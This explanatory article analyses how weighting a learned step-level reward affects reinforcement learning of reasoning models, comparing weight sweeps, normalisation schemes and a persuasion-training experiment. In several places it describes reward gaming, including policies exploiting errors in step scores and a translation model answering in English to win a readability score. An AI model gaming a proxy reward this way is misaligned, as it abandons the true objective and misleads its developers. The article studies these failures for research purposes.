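# Giving a learned step-level reward too much weight when training a reasoning model

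## How step-level rewards enter the training of reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers often train one with two kinds of reward at once, one for a correct final answer and one for each step. A second, learned model assigns the step rewards. Wang, Zhao and Dou (2026) concluded in *ProRAG* that when the step reward carries too much weight, the reasoning model fits the errors in the step scores at the expense of the goal those scores are meant to measure.

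When Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, was trained to answer questions that take several searches of Wikipedia, its accuracy rose and then fell as the step-level reward was given more weight. Such a fall could come from noise in the step scores, from the model learning to exploit consistent errors in them, or from the scores measuring something other than progress towards the answer. Papers differ in what the weight multiplies, and knowing this helps in judging these explanations.

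### Learning from the final answer

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. In each round of training, the policy generates several outputs for a question, a checker gives each one a number (the reward), and an update makes the tokens (word fragments) of the better outputs more probable and those of the worse outputs less probable. In mathematics, the reward is typically 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, which is called an outcome reward. As *VeriGate* (2026) explains, this reward is reliable and hard to exploit as long as the checker is sound, but it is sparse.

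An outcome reward is sparse, meaning it gives one number for the whole output. Suppose a thirty-step solution has a wrong sign in step 12 and a second slip in step 19 that cancels it. The answer is right, so the update strengthens all thirty steps, including the two wrong ones. If one bad step makes a thirty-step solution fail, the update also weakens the twenty-nine sound steps. Bad steps lead to wrong answers more often than good steps do, so the difference shows up over enough samples, but long outputs need a great many. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem. An outcome reward reinforces what Wang and colleagues call "process hallucinations", which are correct answers that rest on flawed logic or redundant searches.

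Step-level rewards are optional, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 without them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek did so because checkable answers provided enough training signal and because the models that score steps introduce their own failure modes.

### The process reward model and its labels

A process reward model, or PRM, takes the question, the steps so far and the newest step as input, and returns a score for the newest step. Developers train it on labelled steps. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), some labels record whether the step is correct, while others record how likely a solution is to reach the right answer from that point on. The two can differ. For example, expanding a bracket may be valid algebra but bring the solution no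 closer to its end.

For PRM800K, the best-known early data set of step labels, human labellers graded 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). Human labelling is expensive, so many developers instead have a model finish the solution N times from a given step, count the M attempts that reach the right answer, and use M/N as the label. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes this procedure with eight attempts per step, so a step gets 0.75 if six succeed. The method requires a known final answer but no human reader. However, its labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, which depends on how capable the model finishing the solution is.

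Labels can also come from another language model acting as a judge. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check each step of 860,000 responses. Wang and colleagues used a tree search to produce pairs of alternative next steps from the same starting point, had GPT-4o pick the more logical step in each pair, and trained the PRM on 8,255 of these choices. Some recent work does not train a scoring model. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), for example, takes its step scores directly from a general-purpose model. Whatever its source, a step score is an estimate and contains errors.

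### Two ways to combine the rewards

The process weight, w, is the number that multiplies the process reward. It is also written as α, β or λ in papers, and it appears in two formulas.

Additive: reward = outcome + w × process

Shared: reward = (1 − w) × outcome + w × process

Wang and colleagues use the additive form and try values of w from 0 to 0.9. In *SCRIBE*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) use the shared form to train models that call external tools, giving a weight of 0.3 to step scores from a judge model and 0.7 to the final answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) and *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) also use the shared form. Both take their step reward from matching against a known solution, so they illustrate the formula but have little bearing on learned scores.

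The difference is easy to overlook because both formulas contain "w × process". In the shared form, raising w also lowers the weight on the answer, so the ratio of the process weight to the answer weight is w/(1 − w), which rises steeply as w increases.

| w | Process weight ÷ outcome weight, additive | Process weight ÷ outcome weight, shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
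| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | no outcome reward left |

The highest setting in *ProRAG*, 0.9, has the same ratio as a shared weight of about 0.47, so the entire sweep fits into the lower half of a shared one. A fall in accuracy near the top of a shared sweep is also harder to interpret, because the vanishing answer reward may have caused it, even if the step model made no mistakes.

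### Advantages and group normalisation

Training updates the policy using each output's advantage rather than its raw reward. The advantage is how much better or worse the output scored than comparable outputs. A positive advantage makes the output more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero.

Most of the work on this question computes advantages with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a separate network to predict what reward to expect. GRPO has the policy write a group of outputs for the same question and takes the group's average as the expectation:

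advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Here is an invented group of four. Each output has an outcome reward and, for simplicity, a single average step score.

| Output | Answer | Outcome reward | Outcome advantage | Step score | Process advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1 | +1.00 | 0.6 | −0.63 |
| B | right | 1 | +1.00 | 0.9 | +1.26 |
| C | wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0.8 | +0.63 |
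| D | wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −1.26 |

The outcome rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so normalizing them gives ±1. The step scores have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.158. The step model scores C, a wrong answer, higher than A, a right one.

*ProRAG* normalises the two rewards separately, multiplies the step reward by the weight w, and adds them. At w = 0.3, output A gets +0.81 and C gets −0.81, so the step reward changes the ranking among the right answers and among the wrong ones, but every right answer still ranks above every wrong one. C overtakes A once w passes 1.58. For the same outputs and step scores, that threshold is above 5 if a developer adds the raw rewards and then normalises the sum, and 0.61 if the developer normalises the rewards separately and combines them in the shared form.

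When the rewards are added before normalisation, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor, so a shared weight of w gives exactly the same advantages as an additive weight of w/(1 − w). This equivalence fails when the rewards are normalised separately. Under the additive form, the spread of the total advantage then grows with w. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, it rises from 1 at w = 0 to about 1.35 at w = 0.9. Varying w therefore changes the size of the updates a little as well as their direction. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the change in size by normalising the weighted total again across the whole training batch.

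### Effective weight

The nominal weight w can therefore be a poor guide to how much the step model influences training. The effective weight is more useful. It is the share of the training signal that comes from the process reward after any summing over steps and rescaling.

Summing step scores can give the step-level reward far more influence than its weight w suggests. If each step scores 0.95 and a correct answer adds 5, thirty steps contribute 28.5, more than five times as much as the answer, even though w is only 1. Subtracting the group mean would cancel the 28.5 if every output in the group received it, but outputs differ in length. A correct ten-step solution with the same step scores receives 9.5 + 5 = 14.5, about half of what a wrong thirty-step solution receives. Even at w = 0.3, the long wrong solution scores higher, by 8.55 to 7.85. If the developer instead scales both terms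 to unit spread before weighting them, the step signal is typically w times the size of the answer signal.

A reward's influence therefore depends on how much it varies within a group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *MO-GRPO* for GRPO with rewards added before normalisation. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 then correlate with the advantage at 0.20 and 0.98, despite equal nominal weights. Normalising each reward separately before adding them brings both correlations to 0.71.

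In their translation experiment, they trained a small Llama model to translate English into easy Japanese, using the sum of a readability score and a translation-accuracy score as the reward. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model answered in English instead of Japanese and earned a readability score of 0.99.

Whether rewards are normalised separately or together affects the balance between them. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) works through a group of four outputs in which one of three rewards supplies about 91% of the variance that GRPO divides by. The paper replaces that divisor with one based on correlations. Because a single divisor still applies to every output in the group, this changes the size of the update but not the balance between the rewards. Only normalising each reward separately resets that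 balance. Doing so also makes the scale of the step model irrelevant, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change its normalised value, as a derivation in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) confirms.

However, normalising scores to unit spread can amplify error. If a step model gives four outputs 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96, normalisation turns them into −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so differences that may be pure error look as large as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports experiments that support this. Dropping the division by the standard deviation improved performance with dense, noisy rewards but made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards. Setting w to 0.3 on normalised scores therefore fixes the size of the step signal, but not how much of that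 signal is information.

When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every outcome advantage is zero, and the step model supplies the whole signal at any w above zero. Very easy and very hard questions produce many such groups, and the ability to train on them is part of the step model's appeal. But if the rewards are added before normalisation, w cancels out in these groups, so a weight of 0.01 pushes the policy exactly as hard as a weight of 1.

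Developers also differ in how they assign step rewards to tokens. In *ProRAG*, each token receives the normalised score of its own step. In *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. If all thirty steps of an output score half a standard deviation above average, the first token gets 0.5 under the *ProRAG* rule and 15 under the *DeepSeekMath* rule. With a weight of 0.3, these become 0.15 and 4.5, so compared with an outcome advantage of about 1, the step reward is small under the first rule and dominates under the second.

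The effective weight of a reward does not by itself determine what the policy learns. In the *GDPO* experiments, Liu and colleagues found that when one reward was much easier to earn than another, the model often maximised the easier one regardless of the weights. The step-level reward could well be the easier one if the step model readily gives high scores.

### The KL penalty

Many training objectives also include a KL penalty, which interacts with w. The penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, includes the penalty directly in the objective, and DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.04.

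The penalty guards against over-optimisation, the stage of training at which the proxy (the measurable score) still rises while the true objective falls. A learned reward tends to be least reliable on text unlike its training data, and the penalty lowers the total reward the policy gets for producing such text.

Several recent recipes omit the KL penalty, including *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), where the stated reason is to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Both rely on checks of the final answer, which offer a policy little to exploit. The loss in *ProRAG* has no KL term either, although its step scores come from a learned model. (The β in that paper is the process weight, though it usually denotes the KL coefficient.) Without the penalty, clipping still limits how far a single round of updates can move a token's probability, but it doesn't limit the total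 change over many rounds. The best process weight in a run without the penalty may therefore be too low for a run that has one.

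## Training runs in which only the weight changes

A sweep is a set of training runs that share every setting except one, here the process weight w. It is the most direct way to test whether a step-level reward can have too much weight, because any difference between the runs should come from w or from chance.

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a weight of 0.3 in question answering with retrieval, and Jiang and Ferraro found a peak at the same weight in mathematics and tool use. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve in emotionally charged dialogue. Other sweeps found no such fall at higher weights. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) got its best mathematics scores at the highest weight it tried, 0.8. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, a model with half a billion parameters did best on the process reward alone. *Reasoning Depth and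 Environment Complexity* varied the weight and adopted 0.8 for logic tasks. *ProSR* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) obtained an almost flat curve for questions about spatial layout in images.

The table's scores are percentages, except those of Zhu and colleagues, which range from −100 to +100. Exact match counts answers identical to the reference, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and AIME24 and AIME25 come from a harder American school competition. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

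| Work | Policy | Source of step scores | Form | Weights tried | Results, in the same order | Runs per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | PRM trained on GPT-4o's choices | additive | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | Exact match 38.3, 40.3, 40.7, 39.2, 38.5, 38.4; F1 46.7, 48.3, 49.2, 47.7, 47.1, 46.8 | one reported |
| Jiang and Ferraro | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GPT-5-mini as judge | shared | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | MATH500 92.1, 95.8, 91.0, 82.7; AIME25 51.7, 63.3, 51.7, 33.4; BFCL 33.3, 51.3, 36.1, 29.9 | average of eight |
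| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | simulated user (Qwen3-Max) | additive, step scores not normalised | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | −4.9 at 0 and +22.4 at 15; best from 10 to 15, lower at 20 | one reported |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | trained PRM | shared | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | AIME24 10.0, 13.3, 13.3, 20.0; AIME25 6.7, 13.3, 6.7, 16.7; MATH500 73.6, 74.4, 75.2, 76.8 | apparently one |
| *Reward Granularity in RLVR* | Qwen2.5-0.5B | match with a reference solution | shared | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1 | GSM8K 53.75, 49.30, 57.40, 61.10, 63.73 | one reported |
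| *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* | 107-million-parameter model | match with a reference solution | shared, paid only if the answer is right | ratio varied | 0.8 adopted | one |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | two penalties based on the policy's own uncertainty | additive | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 for each penalty | Average accuracy 68.5, 69.3, 69.0 and 68.8, 69.3, 69.1 | one reported |

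### Where performance peaks and then drops

In the retrieval sweep, a weight of 0.1 already brings 2.0 of the 2.4 points of exact match that the step reward adds at its best. The score drops by 1.5 points between 0.3 and 0.5, then levels off, reaching 38.4 at w = 0.9 against 38.3 with no step reward. F1 follows the same pattern. Within this range, giving the PRM too much weight erases its gain but does not push the score below the level without it. At 0.9, the highest weight tested, the normalised step signal is still slightly smaller than the answer signal. Accuracy might fall below the starting level at a higher weight, such as 2, but nobody tested this.

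The same paper lists a "GRPO baseline", also trained on the outcome reward alone, with an exact match of 33.6. This is not the sweep's w = 0 run, because it starts from a different model. Before the sweep, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the policy on solutions that reached the right answer, keeping only steps that the PRM scored well. This fine-tuning alone raises exact match from 29.0 to 34.1, and the GRPO baseline doesn't include it. Using that baseline as the w = 0 run would make the step reward appear to add 7.1 points instead of 2.4.

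The policy at w = 0 has therefore already learned from the PRM once. From the unrefined start, the full method reaches 38.2, about five points above the GRPO baseline. That gain is roughly twice what the step reward adds from the refined start. A sweep from the unrefined model would probably have a taller peak, even though the PRM would make the same kinds of error. The height of the curve depends on what the policy has already learned as well as on the quality of the step scores.

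The benchmark scores also make it unclear why the step reward helps. Most of that five-point gain comes from PopQA, a set of factual questions that the trained model nearly always answers after a single step. Exact match rises from 30.2 to 47.3 on PopQA but goes from 23.5 to 23.2 on MuSiQue, a demanding multi-step set. If the step reward worked mainly by locating the faulty step in a long chain, one would expect MuSiQue to gain more, although the initial fine-tuning used MuSiQue and may have left little to gain there. The gain could also come from better formatting, because the step reward in this paper is the PRM's score plus a bonus for using the required tags correctly. The weight w multiplies both, so the sweep cannot separate their effects.

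Jiang and Ferraro found a much larger drop. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered MATH500 by 13.1 points, BFCL by 21.4 and AIME25 by 29.9. All three scores ended below those of the untrained model, which were 89.1 on MATH500, 33.0 on BFCL and 43.3 on AIME25. The shrinking answer reward in the shared form is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. A run with too little answer reward might fail to improve, but it would not normally end six points worse on MATH500 than before training. Some of the damage presumably comes from what the model learned from the step reward, or from unstable training.

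The left side of this curve is less informative. It has no run at w = 0, and the peak in tool use comes from a single setting. Tool use is 33.3 at w = 0.1, barely above the untrained level of 33.0, then rises 18 points at w = 0.3 and falls 15 points at w = 0.5.

In the same paper, raising the weight of the step scores from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered benchmark results at least as much as removing the judge's checklists, and more than twice as much on BFCL. In the paper's method, the judge marks each subgoal from 0 to 3 against a checklist for the skill involved, for instance whether the solution respected a strict inequality. A simpler baseline has the same judge score individual steps without checklists. At the standard weight of 0.3, this baseline scores 92.3 on MATH500, 51.7 on AIME25 and 44.6 on BFCL. The method with checklists scores 91.0, 51.7 and 36.1 at a weight of 0.5.

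Two details make it hard to apply the 0.3 weight to other systems. First, if the marks of 0 to 3 enter the formula unscaled, a perfect set of steps contributes 0.9 at w = 0.3 and a correct answer contributes 0.7, so the "moderate" weight would already favour the steps. Second, the method rebuilds the checklists every 1,000 training steps from the solutions the policy has been writing. Policies trained at different weights write different solutions, so over time the runs differ somewhat in how they are graded, as well as in the weight.

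The dialogue sweep used weights of up to 20, which look extreme only because of the units. Zhu and colleagues have a language model play an upset or distrustful user. After each reply from the policy, this simulator updates two ratings from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship. The outcome reward depends on where the ratings end up. The process reward for a turn is the average improvement in the two ratings, divided by 100, and the training method subtracts the dialogue's mean from it:

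advantage of a turn = normalised outcome + w × (turn reward − mean turn reward in the dialogue)

The normalised outcome is typically around 1, and the term in brackets is around 0.01. A turn that scores 0.02 above the dialogue's average gains 0.3 at w = 15 and 0.4 at w = 20. In the retrieval sweep, a step one standard deviation above average would gain about the same amounts at weights of 0.3 and 0.4 respectively.

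Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to −4.9 without the process reward and to +22.4 with the reward weighted at w = 15. The score was lower at w = 20, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that too much weight on the process signal may be the reason. They show the drop on a graph but don't give its size in the text, so it is weaker evidence than the other two.

In this case, the step scores can hardly conflict with the goal. Apart from clipping at the ends of the scale, the turn rewards of a dialogue add up to the total change in the ratings, and the outcome reward is the same change, rescaled. The evaluation uses the same simulator, so any error in its ratings affects the process reward, the outcome reward and the test score alike. A drop in the test score is therefore hard to attribute to a step scorer that favours different dialogues from the ones that score well. Credit could still go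 to the wrong turn. For example, a reply that soothes the user at once may make the next three turns harder, but a high w would still reinforce it.

Subtracting the mean makes the process terms of a dialogue sum to zero, so they redistribute credit between turns without changing the dialogue's total reward. Without this step, the model reached only +10.0, and its training reward began to decline soon after turning positive. Letting the process reward change the ranking of whole dialogues therefore lowered the result by 12 points, even with w fixed at 15.

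### Where performance keeps rising

Zou and colleagues conclude from their sweep that weighting the PRM more heavily makes training more effective. Their policy did best on all three benchmarks at w = 0.8. In the shared form, that setting gives the process reward four times the weight of the outcome reward, well beyond the point where Jiang and Ferraro saw a collapse.

The paper adds the two rewards before normalising, however, so the effective weight of the step reward may have been much smaller than the nominal one. If the answer reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 in a group and the PRM's score has one of 0.1, the step signal at w = 0.8 is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 times the size of the answer signal, which is within the range that Wang and colleagues covered. If the two rewards vary equally, the step signal is 4 times the size of the answer signal. The standard deviations during training would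 show which case is closer.

The PRM score that w multiplies is also different, because it combines the average over steps with a second score for the whole output. To train that second score, Zou and colleagues had a strong language model extract the general strategy from a solution, gave the strategy to a policy model, and recorded how often the policy model then solved the problem. Part of the "process" reward is therefore an estimate of whether the approach leads to right answers, so raising w takes less weight away from correctness than the formula suggests.

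The sweep has no run with w = 0, but the paper's main comparison includes a policy trained on the outcome reward alone. Averaged over 16 runs, it scored 12.9 on AIME24, 11.1 on AIME25 and 73.6 on MATH500. Compared with that policy, a weight of 0.1 brought no visible gain on any of the three benchmarks. The policy trained with the PRM in the main comparison scored 16.3, 17.1 and 77.2, also averaged over 16 runs, so the benefit of the PRM is better supported than the shape of the curve.

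The rise is steeper in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. Its process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 63.73% of the GSM8K test when trained on this reward alone, ten percentage points more than with the outcome reward alone. However, the two rewards overlap, because the last calculation in a GSM8K reference solution normally produces the answer. A model trained without the outcome reward therefore still gets some credit for reaching the correct answer.

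The odd result is at w = 0.1, where accuracy was 4.45 points lower than with no process reward. The paper suggests that the two signals conflicted, which is possible, but the conflict would have to disappear by w = 0.5. The drop could also be due to chance in a single training run. If chance can change a score by more than four points, it can also explain the 2.63-point difference between w = 0.9 and the process reward alone, in which case the sweep doesn't show which of those is better.

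The reasoning also got worse between w = 0.9 and w = 1 (process reward only), a decline that accuracy doesn't measure. On 45 test questions, the share of solutions that were logically well formed was 0.60 for the model trained at w = 0.9, 0.40 for the outcome-only model and 0.22 for the process-only model. The process-only solutions also differed most from the reference length, by 6.49 steps on average, against 3.49 at w = 0.9. Even the share of steps that earned the process reward was lowest for the process-only model, at 0.64 against 0.77 for the outcome-only model. The paper's abstract states that the process-only model had more valid steps and better solution lengths, which the paper's table contradicts. The sample is small, but the gap between 27 well-formed solutions out of 45 and 10 out of 45 is large enough to take seriously.

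*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* trains on stories about who owns which object and who is related to whom. A computer program generates each story and its correct chain of reasoning. An output earns nothing if the answer is wrong, 0.2 if only the answer is right, and 1 if the whole chain matches too. This avoids the usual danger of a high w, because a plausible chain with a wrong answer would earn nothing even at w = 1. The evaluation also counts an output as correct only if both chain and answer match, so the process reward directly measures part of the true objective. One would expect a high process weight to work in this design, and it has little bearing on a learned PRM used to improve answers.

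*ProSR* adds two penalties to the outcome reward. One applies when the model's pattern of uncertainty stays much the same after a blank picture replaces the real one, and the other applies when uncertainty rises again late in the reasoning. Together they raise average accuracy from 64.0 to 69.3, but changing either weight by a factor of four changes accuracy by less than a point. This may be because each penalty falls to zero once the model stops the behaviour it penalises. By the end of training at the standard weights, the late rise occurred in only 0.17% of outputs, compared with 17.92% under the outcome reward alone, so the weight on that penalty affected very few outputs. A PRM's score keeps distinguishing between outputs for as long as they differ, so its weight matters throughout training.

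### Whether exact step checks explain the difference

The two studies that score steps by comparing them with a reference solution found no fall in their main measure. In the three that did find a fall, the scores came from a learned model, a judge and a simulator. One possible explanation is that a high weight is harmful only when it amplifies estimation error, and exact checks contain little such error.

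The results from Zou and colleagues are an exception to the pattern, since their step scores come from a learned model and performance kept rising up to a weight of 0.8. This evidence is not decisive, because the effective weight in their runs may have been low and the results on the two AIME sets are very noisy. But without it, the pattern is based on five studies that differ in almost everything else.

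The studies also differ in the policies they trained. Those with exact checks used models of 0.5 billion and 107 million parameters, and the others used models of 4 to 8 billion. A weak policy has more to gain from step rewards, however accurate they are. If it solves a question one time in ten, a group of five outputs contains no right answer 59% of the time, and then only the step rewards provide a training signal. Jiang and Ferraro started from a model that already solved 89.1% of MATH500, so its score could rise only a little but could fall a long way.

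The design of the rewards is another possible explanation. In the GSM8K study the process reward includes the final calculation, and in the logic study it is given only for right answers. Either feature would protect accuracy at a high weight even if many of the step scores were wrong. Matching can also fail to recognise a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference. This error is systematic, so a policy can learn to avoid it by imitating the reference. The process-only model's poor reasoning on GSM8K also suggests that exact checks do not make a reward safe to maximise.

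The dialogue results support the same conclusion, because performance dropped at a high weight even though the step scores and the final score came from the same ratings. So performance can apparently fall even when the step scores reflect the goal correctly, and the absence of a fall does not show that they do. A proper test would keep the policy, the questions and the formula fixed and change only the accuracy of the step scores, for instance by adding a known amount of error to exact ones.

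### Chance, and the cause of the drop

Most of these sweeps cover four to six weights, with one training run at each. Some of the differences are small enough for the choice of test questions alone to matter. Bamboogle, a benchmark with only 125 questions, makes up one fifth of the average in the retrieval sweep. At an accuracy of 45%, its standard error is about 4.4 points, which adds 0.9 points of uncertainty to the average. The average falls 2.3 points in total from its peak. Testing every run on the same questions cancels some of this uncertainty, but not the variation between training runs, which the sweep does not measure. Wang and colleagues test whether the gain over their strongest competitor is statistically significant, but that comparison is between methods, not weights.

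The order of the scores gives a little more confidence that the peak is real. If w had no effect and the six scores were ordered by chance, they would rise to a single peak and then fall in only 30 of the 720 possible orders, or about 4% of the time. The height of the peak, which is also the paper's headline result, is less certain because the best of six noisy scores is usually helped by luck.

The sweep by Zou and colleagues is weaker evidence than its steady rise suggests. On MATH500, the model trained with w = 0.8 solved 16 more of the 500 problems than the one trained with w = 0.1, but the standard error of a single score is about ten problems, or two percentage points. All the AIME scores are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a single attempt at 30 problems. (The paper gives AIME25 as 15 problems, but 16.7% is not a possible score in one attempt at 15.) The AIME25 scores of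 6.7, 13.3, 6.7 and 16.7% would then be two, four, two and five correct answers.

By contrast, question sampling cannot plausibly explain the drops that Jiang and Ferraro report. They average each score over eight runs, but these are probably eight rounds of answers from one trained model, so averaging would not reduce the variation between training runs. Training runs sometimes go wrong for reasons unrelated to the reward. That is less likely here because scores fell on three benchmarks at weights of both 0.5 and 0.7, but ruling it out would require repeated training at each weight. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, which also has one training run per setting, warns against treating gaps of a few points as a reliable ranking.

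Even a perfectly measured curve would not establish the cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in the PRM's scores are responsible, but the sweep does not test this interpretation. Their one check on the step labels compared GPT-4o's choices with human judgement on 50 pairs and found 96% agreement. That check covered the data used to train the PRM and did not measure how accurate the PRM is on the text that the policy writes late in training, after many updates towards higher scores.

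Consistent errors that the policy learns to exploit, or scores that measure the wrong thing, would produce the same curve. To tell the three explanations apart, we need to know what the policy did differently at the higher weight and whether its step scores rose while its accuracy fell. Accuracy figures alone don't show either, but an experiment on persuasion did identify the cause of its own drop.

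## A case where the cause of the drop was traced

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to persuade a simulated person over several turns. Their method, PROBE-RPO, rewards each turn by how far it shifts that person's beliefs. At the one training step where they compared all three weights, a moderate weight on this reward more than doubled the rate of full agreement, and doubling the weight lost nearly all of the gain. The paper reports the person's beliefs as well as the result of each conversation, so readers can see what the overweighted policy learned to do instead.

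### The simulated person and the two rewards

A second model, Qwen3-14B, plays the person to be persuaded, and its parameters stay fixed. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer wants a senior doctor to give up a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer. The doctor's instructions include a secret and a type of resistance that are hidden from the policy. A conversation can end in full acceptance, conditional acceptance, rejection or no decision. Conditional acceptance means the person would agree once one outside item, such as a price quote, is verified. The policy then has about two more turns to secure full acceptance.

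The outcome reward is 3 for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model adds between −2 and +2 for the quality of the persuasion, which includes asking about concerns before arguing. A conditional acceptance with a judge score of +2 therefore earns 3, the same as a full acceptance with a score of 0.

The process reward comes from three yes/no questions, or probes, that the training software puts to the simulated person after each turn. The questions are whether the persuader understands the person's worries, whether the persuasion is effective, and whether the person feels more open to the proposal than before. The belief score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the three questions, so it runs from −1 to +1.

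turn reward = (belief after the turn − belief before it) ÷ 2

The software asks the questions in a copy of the conversation and then discards the copy, so the questions do not influence the dialogue. The turn rewards are a form of potential-based shaping. They add up to half the total change in belief, so making a conversation longer does not in itself increase the total reward.

### Results at three weights

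Liu and colleagues trained three runs that differed only in the process weight. They tested seven checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) on 120 scenarios kept out of training. All seven came from steps 50 to 80 of a 182-step schedule. The table's last column covers only conversations that ended with a belief score above 0.5.

| w | Step | Full acceptance, % | Conditional, % | No decision, % | Rejection, % | Mean final belief | Full acceptance where belief was high, % |
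|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 40.0 | 15.0 | +0.46 | 31.7 |
| 0 | 80 | 35.8 | 20.8 | 39.2 | 4.2 | +0.56 | 45.2 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 52.5 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 9.2 | +0.67 | 67.0 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 50.8 | 14.2 | 26.7 | 8.3 | +0.56 | 70.1 |
| 1 | 50 | 30.0 | 34.2 | 28.3 | 7.5 | +0.67 | 38.5 |
| 1 | 60 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 34.2 | 10.8 | +0.58 | 35.3 |
| 1 | 80 | 17.5 | 43.3 | 29.2 | 10.0 | +0.58 | 22.4 |

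At step 60, the only step with results for all three runs, full acceptance was 21.7%, 52.5% and 25.0%. With 120 scenarios, each figure has a standard error of about four or five points. The middle weight's lead is far larger than that, but the other two results are too close to tell apart.

The high weight looks worse at the later checkpoints. Between steps 60 and 80, the outcome-only run gained 14 points, while the run at w = 1 lost 7.5 and fell to about half the outcome-only level. The damage evidently built up during training. The outcome-only run was still improving at its last test, so with more training it might have closed some of the gap to the middle weight.

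Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on the process reward alone. It reached 19.2% full acceptance and 37.5% conditional acceptance, similar to the w = 1 run at step 80.

### Groups without an outcome signal

The low result at w = 0 has a partly mechanical explanation, because groups with tied outcomes give GRPO no outcome signal. For right-or-wrong rewards, the probability of such a group is

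pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

where p is the chance of success on that question and G is the group size. At p = 0.9 and G = 4, it is 66%.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged one run on grade-school mathematics with groups of four answers per question. In 69% of the groups, the answers were all right or all wrong. Accuracy averaged 28.4% over seven such runs, barely above the untrained model's 25.5%. It rose to 73.8% when the researchers gave every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the rest of the group. Ordinary group averaging reached 81.7% with groups of eight, but this doubled the number of outputs per question.

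Hard questions make the problem persist. In *VeriGate*, with eight outputs per question, between 42% and 83% of questions had no right answer before training, depending on the model and data set. One pass through the data lowered these shares by less than six percentage points. Easy questions add to the problem later, once the policy gets them right every time, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows. The training system *DAPO* (2025) discards groups whose outputs are all wrong or all right and samples more questions until the batch is full.

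A step reward can rank outputs that the outcome reward leaves tied. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents, gives the example of four failed conversations that all earn 0 for the outcome but 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 for progress. In the persuasion study, 21.0% of groups had no outcome signal at w = 0, and the share reached about 35% by step 180. At w = 0.5, 10.3% of groups had no outcome signal, but the belief reward still separated the outputs in 83% of them, leaving fewer than 2% of all groups with no training signal.

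The weight also still controls how strongly the belief reward counts in these groups, unlike in methods that add the rewards before normalising, because PROBE-RPO does not divide the belief reward by its standard deviation. Gwak and Ritter (2026) add the rewards first in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. They cap their extra reward at 0.05 in either direction, but it still produces full-sized advantages when all the answers in a group agree.

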